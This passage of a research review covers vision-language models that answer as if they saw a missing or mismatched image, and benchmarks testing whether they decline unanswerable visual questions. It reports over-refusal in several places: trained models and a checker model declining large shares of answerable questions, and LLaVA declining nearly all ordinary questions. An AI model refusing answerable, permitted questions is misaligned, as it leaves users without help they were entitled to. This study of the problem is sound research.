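| VQA-RAD (medical scans) | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA (medical exams) | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The hidden states contain some information about the label that the wording does not, mainly on medical scans. Accuracy on the scans rose to 96% or more when the probe used the difference between the hidden states with and without the picture. However, the probe may only be detecting whether the model declined to answer without the picture, since the labels depend on that.

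Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two mechanisms. One is a textual bias, in which the model ignores the picture and answers from patterns in the question. The other is a spurious image, in which the model forms an internal representation of visual content that is not there and answers from that. For example, a model asked where an insect is native to might say "North America" from a textual bias, because that is a common answer, or it might form a spurious image and answer as if it had seen a monarch butterfly.

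To estimate how much a question reveals about its answer, they define a Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

If the question raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 30%, the index is 1.10 with natural logarithms. For Ovis, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on the medical scans, where the wording made the right answer less likely. Another model classified 98% of the mirage-like answers about scans as responses to questions that a person could not answer without the picture, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that mirages about scans come mostly from spurious images, and that both mechanisms produce mirages on the other benchmarks.

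If that were right, probes should work better when trained only on questions that need the picture, but on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA these probes reached about 58%, compared with 60% to 61% for probes trained only on questions that a person could answer from the text. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that a person and a model may need the picture for different questions. They present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis, and testing it would require changing the hidden states and seeing whether the answers change.

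### Why ordinary training permits it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, traced mirages to the way developers train these models. In ordinary training, a model receives a picture, a question and the right answer, and its loss is larger the less probable it considered that answer. A model that uses the picture perfectly can bring its average loss down to H(A | Q, V), the entropy of the answer given the question and the picture. A model that ignores the picture can reach H(A | Q), the entropy given the question alone. The gap between them is the information that the picture adds:

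I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The more predictable the answers are from the questions, the less training penalises a model for ignoring the image. Suppose that 90% of the insects in the training data come from Europe and 10% from North America, and that each photograph is enough to tell which region the insect comes from. A model that ignores the photographs and gives Europe a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.47 bits, while a perfect model has a loss of zero. If the two regions were equally common, a model that ignored the photographs would have an average loss of at least one bit.

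The argument shows that ordinary training can let a model ignore images, but not that it always does. Ahmed and colleagues found that seeing the picture raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points across the ten kinds of picture they studied. Where the gain is large, a model is heavily penalized for ignoring the picture.

Their second point concerns pictures that are missing or do not match the question. Ordinary training data contain no such examples, so the loss never depends on how the model responds to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model fills the gap by averaging over the pictures that usually accompany such a question:

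p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) p(v | q), summed over possible images v

If 70% of the photographs that come with a question about an insect's origin show monarchs, and the rest show pale tussocks, the model would answer "North America" with a probability of about 70%. The image it invents is then a guess based on the question. This would also explain the alarming diagnoses in *Mirage*, because people tend to collect and ask about scans that show something wrong. However, this explanation assumes that the model averages over the images likely to come with a question, which Ahmed and colleagues do not test directly.

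### Training on blank and mismatched pictures

Their remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first adjusts the layer that passes image information to the language model, so that a question's representation is closer to that of its own picture than to those of four other pictures. The second, support completion, adds the missing examples by pairing each training question with the right picture, a blank one, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of a different kind. The model learns to answer in the first case and decline in the other three.

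Ahmed and colleagues trained ten base models, some more than once, producing 15 versions. They tested each on 1,000 new questions, again with four pictures per question. Before training, the models answered as if the picture were valid in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases where it was blank or wrong. Afterwards they did so in 2.9% to 18.1%. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

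| Picture and response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blank: mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong picture, different kind: mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong picture, same kind: mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right picture: wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |
| Right picture: correct answer | 47.0% | 49.1% |

The remaining mirages come mostly from wrong pictures of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. These are also the mistakes a user would find hardest to notice. On a separate benchmark, MMStar, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. The true rates are probably lower before and after training, because the automatic grader flagged more mirages than human annotators did.

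The share of answerable questions that models wrongly declined varied widely between training runs. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was 3.5% in one run and 25.0% in another. One version of InternVL3-8B produced mirages in only 2.9% of cases, but it wrongly declined 44.3% of answerable questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

A further experiment used only the second stage and varied the training examples. It shows that the harm is partly hidden even where accuracy seems unchanged.

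| Training examples for Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mirages | Wrongly declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Right pictures only | 96.4% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Right pictures, plus unanswerable questions about them | 77.3% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
| Right and blank pictures | 61.1% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| All four kinds | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

Practice at answering raises accuracy by itself, so TIDE's second stage appears to lose no accuracy when compared with the untrained model. However, it scores 4.4 points lower than the same training without the examples of declining.

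The second row is also the best evidence for the argument about ordinary training. Further training on answerable questions more than doubled the mirage rate. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid pictures didn't prevent this, and training on blank pictures stopped mirages only for blank pictures. The model learned to decline questions about mismatched pictures only when it was trained on such pictures.

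The first stage seems to contribute little. Used alone, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. Ahmed and colleagues prove that no model that ignores images can be optimal under a related training objective, but when they trained with that objective, mirages stayed near their original level. The proof doesn't cover the version in TIDE, which compares images with questions without considering the answers.

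Training on mismatched pictures also changed how the model responds to blur. As the researchers blurred valid pictures, the model trained only on the second stage went from declining 22.2% of the questions to 74.8%. The stated confidence of most small models responds much less to blur. But the training taught only two reasons for declining, that the image is blank and that it doesn't show what the question asks about. Neither reason is accurate when the question is about a moth that is in the picture but blurred.

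### When a picture contradicts expectation

When a picture contradicts what a model has learned, it is easier to tell which of the two an answer came from. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, used 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked five models what colour the object in the picture was and what colour that kind of object usually is.

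The models mostly gave the colour shown in the picture, even when asked for the object's usual colour. Their accuracy was at least 86% when they were asked about the object in the picture. The first two columns of numbers below give their accuracy on the question about the usual colour.

| Model | Normal picture | Recoloured picture | Usual-colour answers switched | Seen-colour answers switched |
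|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 95.1% | 17.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 95.7% | 55.7% | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.7% | 21.7% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 91.7% | 32.4% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 93.0% | 44.6% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

The last two columns come from an experiment on the models' attention heads, the units in a transformer that move information between tokens. Lietzow and colleagues ran each model twice on the same recoloured picture, once with each question, then copied the output of one head at a time from one run into the other. Copying had a marked effect for only 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads, most of them in the second half of the network.

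The researchers then switched off the heads that had carried the answer between runs. Most answers of "red" changed to "blue", but answers of "blue" rarely changed. They conclude that the model reports what it sees by default and needs a few late heads to report what it has learned instead. Some of these heads redirect information, and others write the answer.

The contrast between the two columns may be partly due to the wording, because the questions differ as well as the answers. When Lietzow and colleagues selected the heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed, switching them off changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the answers about the seen colour. Those figures are still below the ones for the usual colour, but the gap is smaller. The pattern also appeared in a second set of unusual pictures, such as a snowman in a desert, although that test had only 17 to 33 examples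 per model.

Three differences may explain why these results seem to conflict with the evidence that expectation can override a picture. In a mirage, the model has no picture that could contradict its expectation. The colour of a large object is about the easiest thing for an image encoder to preserve, while a small detail may reach the language model too weakly to correct a strong expectation. Finally, Lietzow and colleagues analysed only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly, which excluded every case in which it called a blue strawberry red when asked what it saw.

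*Mirage* provides some evidence that such cases are common on harder questions. Asadi and colleagues removed every MicroVQA question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. On the remaining 240, GPT-5.1 was right 15.4% of the time with the image, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. One explanation is that the wording suggests a wrong answer, and the model often keeps that answer even when it has the microscope image. The model's answer therefore seems to follow the image when the relevant feature is plain and clearly detected, and to depend more on expectation when the feature is hard to make out.

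### Confident answers that hardly change

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured how much individual answers depend on the part of the picture that matters. Automatic tools found the object named in the question and blurred it. Zhang then compared the model's probabilities for its next token before and after, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

VSI = Σ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

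Here p(v) is the probability of token v with the original picture and q(v) is its probability with the blurred one. If blurring changes "yes" from 90% to 80% and "no" from 10% to 20%, the Visual Sensitivity Index is 0.04, using natural logarithms. If blurring changes both to 50%, the index is 0.37. Zhang counts an answer as insensitive when the index is below 0.05.

Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of answers were insensitive, but the models may still have used the pictures. In a check on Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% of answers were insensitive to blurring the object, but only 6% were insensitive to blurring the whole picture. The surroundings may have been enough to answer some questions, and the tools may have blurred the wrong area for others.

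Zhang argues that the information reaches the image encoder but does not affect the answer. On 83 insensitive examples, probes on the models' encoders distinguished blurred pictures from clear ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the most likely token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. However, these figures measure different things, because a model can detect that a picture of a dog is blurred and still be right not to change its answer.

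Wrong answers are more worrying. Zhang took the least sensitive fifth of the answers for each model and benchmark. On HallusionBench, which includes many charts and diagrams, typically 25% to 30% of these were wrong despite the model's internal confidence being above its median. In six examples, three models all gave the wrong answer with more than 99% confidence, and blurring the object barely changed their probabilities. A confidence threshold would have accepted all of these answers.

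Low sensitivity is not a reliable sign of error by itself. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of its least sensitive answers wrong and none of its most sensitive ones. But on MMVP, a set of basic visual questions, it got 15% of its least sensitive answers wrong and 25% of its most sensitive ones.

Zhang therefore recommends combining the index with other signals. Internal confidence was the best predictor of errors in 10 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, a combined score was best in seven, and the index alone in one. The index performed best when whole pictures in MMStar were blurred, predicting Qwen2.5-VL-32B's errors with an AUROC of 0.85 on 34 mathematics questions and 0.87 on 46 science questions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.29, so the answers that depended most on the picture were more often wrong. Developers can also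 reward dependence on the image during training, but a model can depend on an image and still misread it.

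## Benchmarks for declining when the image lacks the answer

Sometimes a picture does not contain the answer to a question, however carefully a model examines it. The accurate response is then to decline, and several benchmarks test whether models do so. How the benchmark builders obtain unanswerable questions affects what a refusal shows.

### Making a question unanswerable

VizWiz (2018), the collection of blind people's photographs and questions, includes questions that were unanswerable without any editing. The photographers could not check their pictures, so what they asked about was sometimes out of frame or too blurred to make out. These failures are realistic, but researchers can't control them, and a single photograph may be blurred, badly framed and paired with a vague question.

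UNK-VQA (2023) alters answerable questions from VQAv2 by changing either the wording or the picture, for instance by masking part of the picture. Chandu and colleagues count about 10,000 questions in the dataset. MM-UPD (2024) takes multiple-choice questions and removes the right option, replaces all the options with unrelated ones, or pairs the question with the wrong picture. In the first two cases the picture may still show the answer, so a refusal is evidence that the model checked the options, not that it noticed something missing from the picture.

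Some edits are also easy to spot. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking what colour the apple is when the picture has no apple. A model can pass such a test by checking whether the named object is present, which is much simpler than judging whether a visible object shows enough detail to answer the question.

### Pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions

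CertainlyUncertain, which Chandu and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025, makes answerable and unanswerable questions hard to tell apart by their wording. It has about 178,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, on 96,000 images. For one part, the researchers erased an object from a photograph, filled the gap with plausible background, and asked about the object in both versions. For the rest, GPT-4 used detailed captions to write an answerable and an unanswerable question about the same image.

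The unanswerable questions fall into five categories, illustrated here with the moth photograph.

| Category | Class | Why there is no certain answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Epistemic | The answer needs facts that the image does not show | Who first described this species? |
| Complexity | Epistemic | The question has too many parts or takes too much effort | How many scales are on its wings? |
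| Extraneous | Epistemic | Something the question needs is missing from the image | What colour is the moth? (after someone has erased the moth) |
| Temporal | Aleatoric | The answer lies in the past or future | Where will the moth land next? |
| Ambiguity | Aleatoric | The question has several readings | Is that one bigger? |

The epistemic class mixes missing facts with missing image content, so a model's average score for the class doesn't show which it handles better. Within the class, models scored lowest in the extraneous category, where the image lacks the content the question asks about.

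The knowledge category also doesn't measure what a particular model knows. Its reference answer is a form of "I don't know" for every model, so a model that knew who first described the species would lose the point for saying so.

The automatic editing made mistakes too. One of the researchers checked about 6,000 extraneous test questions by hand and threw out around 1,200, some because the object was still visible. The researchers describe no such check for the training questions.

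### A score that combines accuracy and confidence

Chandu and colleagues also propose a new measure, confidence-weighted accuracy. It uses P(True) as the confidence in each answer, adding it to the score if the answer is right, subtracting it if the answer is wrong, and adding half of it if the answer is partly right.

For the ten insect photographs, the separating pattern scores (9 × 0.95 − 0.45) / 10 = 0.81, the constant pattern 0.72 and the timid pattern 0.26. Like the Brier score, this measure ranks the separating pattern first.

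However, the score rewards overconfidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence c, the expected score is c × (2p − 1). Whenever p is above 50%, the model scores highest by reporting 100% confidence. On the insect photographs, a model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would score 0.80, more than the perfectly calibrated constant pattern.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model from 2023, on their training questions. The table compares this fine-tuning with other methods. The last column is the calibration error the researchers report for "I don't know".

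| Method | Accuracy | Confidence-weighted accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.9% | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Declining below a confidence threshold | 66.9% | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary visual questions | 62.6% | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuning on CertainlyUncertain | 78.6% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Training to prefer each answer to its twin's | 69.3% | 0.19 | 0.78 |

The gain carried over to UNK-VQA, where accuracy rose from 41% to 61%. But accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 73.0% to 69.8%, and the score on AMBER, a test for invented objects and attributes, fell from 87.7 to 81.3. When the researchers mixed in ordinary training questions, the model scored 77.3% on VQAv2, the same as when trained on the ordinary questions alone, and its AMBER score fell less.

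### Why a high refusal rate can mislead

VisionTrap contains 300 pictures of impossible or fictional things, each with five questions. For a picture of a mechanical horse, one question is what the horse consumes to keep its machinery running. LLaVA-7B declined 96.7% of these questions, more than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when Saadat and colleagues gave it 1,000 ordinary, answerable questions from VQAv2, it declined 97.2% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest refusal rate on the impossible pictures, about 60%, but it declined only 15% of the answerable questions, so it distinguished the two kinds of question better than LLaVA-7B did.

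The prompt probably caused LLaVA's refusals. It called for only an option number, or 5 if the answer was uncertain, but the question had no options, so the only number available was the one that meant declining. With four answer options added, LLaVA almost never declined and mostly chose the first option.

The opposite error occurred when some models objected that "the premise of the question is nonsensical" but did not return a 5, and Saadat and colleagues counted these replies as attempts to answer.

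A benchmark therefore also needs to include answerable questions and report how many of them a model declines. Accuracy on these questions is an imperfect substitute because it also falls when a model answers wrongly.

### Giving a model permission to decline

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested newer models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 questions, of which 942 are unanswerable. Of the total, 553 come from the science, engineering and medical parts of MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, and 1,526 come from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents.

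The researchers designed 22 ways to make a question unanswerable, 13 for MMMU and nine for documents, and chose among them based on where the needed information was. If an MMMU question depended on the image, they could crop, mask, blur or darken it. If the text carried most of the information, they rewrote the question. In documents, they hid pages, altered numbers, added contradictory notes or asked about years that the document didn't cover.

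Two vision-language models then judged whether each altered question was unanswerable, and people reviewed the cases where the two disagreed. Human annotators checked a sample of the questions that passed and confirmed that 98% were unanswerable.

Madhusudhan and colleagues gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B two versions of the instructions. In the standard version, they asked for a final answer and didn't mention declining. In the strong version, they warned that the user would be imprisoned and fined for mistakes, and told the model to reply "I Don't Know" if it was unsure.

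| Model and questions | Declined unanswerable: standard | Declined unanswerable: strong | Answerable correct: standard | Answerable correct: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MMMU | 1.2% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5, MMMU | 4.9% | 37.2% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, MMMU | 4.0% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 17.0% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5, documents | 2.0% | 53.5% | 62.9% | 61.2% |
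| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, documents | 3.6% | 37.9% | 58.2% | 59.8% |

The strong instruction made models decline far more of the unanswerable questions, with fairly little harm to their performance on the answerable ones. The overall refusal rates imply that they wrongly declined between about 2% and 11% of the answerable questions. The largest loss of accuracy was 6.5 points, for GPT-5 on MMMU.

The models may therefore have been able to detect the problem despite their low rates under the standard instruction. When asked directly during the quality check, two models from the same family as models in the test had judged most of these questions unanswerable. But the check favoured questions that such models could recognise as unanswerable, so they may be worse at recognising the ones it filtered out.

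In another condition, the researchers made no threats. They kept the standard instruction but asked for a confidence from 1 to 5, and counted any answer with a confidence of 3 or less as a refusal. By this rule, GPT-5 declined 58.6% of the unanswerable document questions, more than under the strong instruction, and got 61.7% of the answerable ones right. Stated confidence was less useful for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MMMU, where the same rule identified 26.6% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers chose the cut-off on the test questions themselves, which probably makes the results look better than they should.

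### Adding a second model as a checker

Madhusudhan and colleagues also had a second copy of each model check the first copy's answer and replace it with "I Don't Know" if the evidence seemed insufficient. With the standard instruction, this check raised the share of unanswerable MMMU questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined from 1.2% to 82.9%. But its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 38.2%, and the overall refusal rate implies that it declined about half of them. This caution is unsurprising because the checker was instructed to treat approving a wrong answer as worse than abstaining.

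GPT-5 struck a better balance, declining 61.7% of the unanswerable MMMU questions and correctly answering 53.6% of the answerable ones. Allowing up to three rounds of feedback between the two copies did not consistently improve the results.

No system scored above 65% on both kinds of question, partly because the answerable questions are hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets only about 61% of the MMMU questions and 67% of the document questions right when it never declines. The researchers estimate that human experts would do far better than any model, but they based this on other benchmarks and did not test any people.

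### Broken questions and damaged images

To see which gaps a model notices, the researchers broke down the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the strong instruction and step-by-step reasoning.

| Source | What the researchers changed | Questions | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Rewrote the question to ask for unavailable or nonexistent things | 65 | 78.5% |
| MMMU | Rewrote the question to allow several answers or contradict itself | 48 | 45.8% |
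| MMMU | Blurred, darkened or barred the image | 60 | 43.3% |
| MMMU | Masked or cropped the image | 80 | 26.2% |
| Documents | Hid or blurred the evidence | 354 | 86.4% |
| Documents | Altered numbers or tables | 196 | 71.4% |
| Documents | Asked about something outside the document's coverage | 54 | 64.8% |
| Documents | Added a note that contradicts the question's content | 85 | 37.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5% of the broken questions but only 26.2% of the questions with masked or cropped images. The groups are small, but the difference is far larger than the reported standard errors of about five points.

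Madhusudhan and colleagues explain that a model can detect the first kind of problem from the text alone. One original question asks how fast the foot of a 25-foot ladder slides away from a wall. The rewritten version refers to two images when there is only one, and describes a ladder that gets longer as it slides. When the image is masked, the question still makes sense and parts of the picture remain, so the model has something to base a guess on.

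This explanation probably covers only some of the broken questions. Others mention an object missing from the picture, which the model has to look at the picture to notice. Running the questions without images would show how many a model can reject from the text alone, but the researchers report no such test.

The accompanying text may also help explain why models answer questions about masked images. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, leading models still scored well above chance.

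The low rate for contradictory notes is less clearly a failure. The researchers left the document's evidence intact and added a false note at the end. A model that gave the original answer despite the note would be marked wrong, although many readers would give the same answer.

### Blurred labels in charts

A model is justified in declining to answer a question about a damaged image only if the rest of the image doesn't reveal what is missing. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tests both cases with SciFigBench, a benchmark containing 250 charts from scientific papers. In 228 tests, the researchers blurred an element that nobody could work out from the rest of the chart, such as the name of a category. In another 215, they blurred something a reader could still work out, such as a value that can be estimated from the axis. Human reviewers confirmed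 the choices.

The first column of results below shows how often models acknowledged the problem when asked directly about an unrecoverable element. The second shows how often they mentioned it when describing the whole chart, and the third shows how often their answers about recoverable elements were correct.

| Model | Admitted when asked | Mentioned in description | Recoverable: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
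| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 23% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7% | 3% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8% | 2% | 14% |

When asked directly, none of the other four models admitted uncertainty in more than 19% of cases. In one chart, the researchers blurred the label "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 reported it as "Customer Support", a category that isn't in the chart. GPT-5.2 invented content in 96% of these tests and admitted uncertainty in 8%, so some replies must have both admitted uncertainty and invented content.

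Chart-reading ability explains little of the difference between the two leading models. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 out of 100 for the quality of its descriptions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.2. Oamen and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness pushes models to give a definite answer to a direct question, which would fit GPT-5.2's higher rate in open descriptions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the reverse pattern, and the study doesn't examine how either company trained its model.

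Inferring recoverable elements from context is often worthwhile. Models got between 14% and 66% of their answers about these elements right, compared with 5% to 14% for unrecoverable ones. The score counts only the answers a model gave, so it wouldn't penalize a model that refused to estimate any recoverable value. This part of the benchmark therefore can't detect excessive caution.

### Hidden objects and more helpful views

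A refusal is more useful if the model also asks for a picture that would show the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, tested this with computer-generated rooms, where they could move the camera or place furniture in front of an object without changing the rest of the scene. Because they knew the full layout, they could measure exactly how much of the object remained visible.

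In the first test, at least 95% of an object was hidden, and models were asked about its position, distance or size. The correct choice was "Cannot determine", which GPT-5.4 chose 21.1% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 51.4%. Models did well when asked only whether the object was visible, so they could often tell that it was hidden but still answered questions that depended on seeing it.

The second test used views in which perspective is misleading, such as when a small chair close to the camera looks larger than a big one farther away. Such a picture may still contain the answer, since perspective cues can sometimes reveal the true sizes. Zhang and colleagues therefore report refusals on this test separately and don't count them as correct.

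The next test measured whether models could pick a better view. In one version, the model saw five views and had to choose the most helpful. In the other, it first had to answer the size question or decline, and saw the five views only if it declined. It passed this version by giving the right size, or by declining and then choosing the most helpful view.

| Model | Declined, hidden object | Misled by perspective | Chose helpful view when asked | Answered correctly, or declined and chose helpful view |
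|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 35.6% | 39.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.4% | 63.5% | 53.7% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 61.1% | 70.9% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.4% | 57.7% | 18.5% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 68.4% | 50.3% | 24.8% |

GPT-5.4 was the best at choosing a view when asked, but its combined score was slightly below the 30% expected from guessing. It gave the right size in 15.6% of cases and declined in 16.7%. Assuming its first answers were the same in both measurements, it then chose the helpful view about three quarters of the times it declined. Its main weakness was therefore failing to notice that it needed another view.

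The combined scores for two of the open models look wrong. InternVL3-8B gave the right size in 29.0% of cases, which should count as passes, but its combined score is zero.

Giving a model the alternative view raised its share of correct size judgments from 25% to 51%. Adding a depth map, which shows how far away each point in the misleading view is, raised the share to only 33%. The depth map also increased the share of answers that followed the misleading appearance, from 57% to 65%.

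Prompting and training mostly made models refuse more often. Prompting GPT-5-mini to check visibility before answering raised its refusal rate for hidden objects from 8.4% to 30.4%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was almost never misled by perspective, but it declined 86.2% of the questions that tested this and answered only 13.8% correctly.

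The effect appears in photographs as well as computer graphics. For 30 of 35 pairs of real objects photographed from different positions, GPT-5-mini contradicted itself about which object was larger, each time favouring the one that looked bigger.

### Scoring the reason for a refusal

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also grades the explanation a model gives for declining. Its 12,158 unanswerable questions, on 2,334 images, fall into four groups: questions that need context from outside the image, questions that assume things the image contradicts, questions that are too vague, and questions that are subjective or philosophical.

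The researchers tested 28 models, which declined 21.3% of the questions on average. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision declined the most, at 55.3%, and QVQ-72B the fewest, at 7.4%, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. These rates are lower than they would be for a random sample of such questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. All five, including Llama-3.2-90B-Vision and QVQ-72B, were also among the 28 tested.

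The average also mixes very different failures. About a third of the questions are subjective, such as whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of all living things. Most models rarely declined these, but answering one means giving an opinion about the scene, not making a false claim about what the picture shows. Because every question is unanswerable, a model that declined everything, as LLaVA nearly did in VisionTrap, would get a perfect refusal rate.

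The reason score makes such a result easier to spot. GPT-4o rated each refusal from 1 to 10, giving 1 to 3 for no real explanation, 4 to 6 for a vague or contradictory one, and 7 to 10 for one that fit the question and the picture. The average was 6.09. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, which declined most often, had the lowest score of all the models.

GPT-4o received a caption and a reference explanation but not the picture. It could check whether a reason was plausible for that type of question, but not whether it matched details missing from the caption. If a model cited blur as the reason it couldn't answer, but the picture was a sharp photograph of a moth, GPT-4o might be unable to detect the error.

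Zhu and colleagues also damaged some of the pictures and repeated their questions with five models. Adding noise generally made the models decline less often, though the questions were still unanswerable. Reducing contrast had mixed effects.

Training raised refusal rates much more than it improved the reasons given for refusing. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good refusals raised InternVL2.5-8B's refusal rate on a separate set of unanswerable questions from 13.1% to 95.7%, but its average reason score fell from 5.10 to 3.32, close to the range for refusals without an explanation. Its accuracy on MMMU fell by less than two points, so it had not stopped answering questions in general. When trained instead with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour a good response over a bad one, the same model declined 96.9% of the unanswerable questions, with a reason score of 4.88.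 The smaller InternVL2.5-2B declined 89.5% after preference optimisation, and its reason score rose slightly, from 6.52 to 6.75.

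## Turning an internal sense of unanswerability into a refusal

Models decline many more unanswerable questions when the prompt allows it. Madhusudhan and colleagues ran their own tests of this kind and conclude that models suppress signs of uncertainty rather than lack them. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) looked for those signs in hidden states and trained models to act on them.

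### Removing clues from the questions

A model can sometimes recognise an unanswerable question without comparing it with the picture. To see how often benchmarks allow this, He and Chen gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the question or only the picture, then trained a small classifier on its hidden states to predict whether the question was answerable.

Given only the question and answer options, a classifier predicted whether MM-UPD items were answerable with 90.2% accuracy overall, and with 99.8% accuracy on the items whose correct option the builders had removed. TUBench has 2,354 questions about code, geometry, tables and photographs. Its builders made table questions unanswerable by blanking out cells, and the classifier was 99.7% accurate on the table questions from the picture alone. On UNK-VQA, it was only 54.0% accurate from the question alone, about what it would get by always choosing "unanswerable".

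He and Chen then built their own benchmark, VAD-R, from unedited photographs. A large Qwen model wrote the questions, and 30,386 remained after a first quality check. He and Chen kept the 8,357 whose answerability was hardest to predict from the wording. A second Qwen model checked the 4,066 unanswerable ones against the photographs and approved 926. Adding an equal number of answerable questions brought the total to 1,852, of which 300 form the test set. A person reviewed 100 of the test questions and confirmed 93 of the annotations.

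Classifiers given only the question or only the picture scored 48% on the test set, compared with 50% for guessing. This is partly because He and Chen had filtered the questions with the same kind of classifier and the same model. A different model might still detect clues in the wording.

Each unanswerable question has one or more of six labels for the missing evidence.

| Label | Share of unanswerable questions | Example with the moth |
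|---|---|---|
| Too small or low resolution | 52.4% | The moth is a speck on a distant wall |
| Occluded or not visible | 44.3% | A leaf covers the wings |
| Cropped or out of frame | 11.4% | The picture cuts off one wing |
| Unreadable text | 11.1% | The specimen's label is blurred |
| Not present | 9.5% | There is no moth |
| Needs outside information | 1.7% | The question asks who first described the species |

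These labels mostly separate degraded evidence from missing evidence, although "occluded" can mean that a moth is partly or completely hidden. The last label applies to only 16 questions, so we can learn almost nothing from VAD-R about how models handle missing facts.

### Answering directly and judging answerability

He and Chen tested eight open and three closed models in two ways. In direct answering, the prompt contained only the question. In explicit judgment, they asked the model whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image, yes or no.

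| Model | Unanswerable, declined when asked directly | Unanswerable, caught when asked to judge | Answerable, wrongly rejected when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Average of three closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
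| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |

When asked directly, the open models never declined an answerable question, and the closed models declined 2.0% of them.

Part of the jump from 11.4% to 78.0% comes from a greater tendency to answer "no", which is clearest in Claude Haiku 4.5. Overall accuracy is a fairer comparison, since half the questions are answerable and guessing scores 50%. The judgment prompt raised accuracy from 55.7% to 77.6% for the open models and from 57.2% to 81.7% for the closed ones.

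That is still a large gain, and for some models a general bias towards "no" can't explain it. GPT-5.4-mini correctly judged all 63 unanswerable counting questions and 94.4% of counting questions overall. When asked the same 63 directly, it declined one. Counting was the hardest skill for direct refusals, and no untrained model declined more than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 11% of them but 67% of the unanswerable questions about where things are.

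Qwen3.6-27B, the open model with the best judgment score, also approved the unanswerable questions, so its 96.7% on them is probably too high. The closed models tested are the cheaper ones in their families, and the strongest models may behave differently.

### The answerability direction

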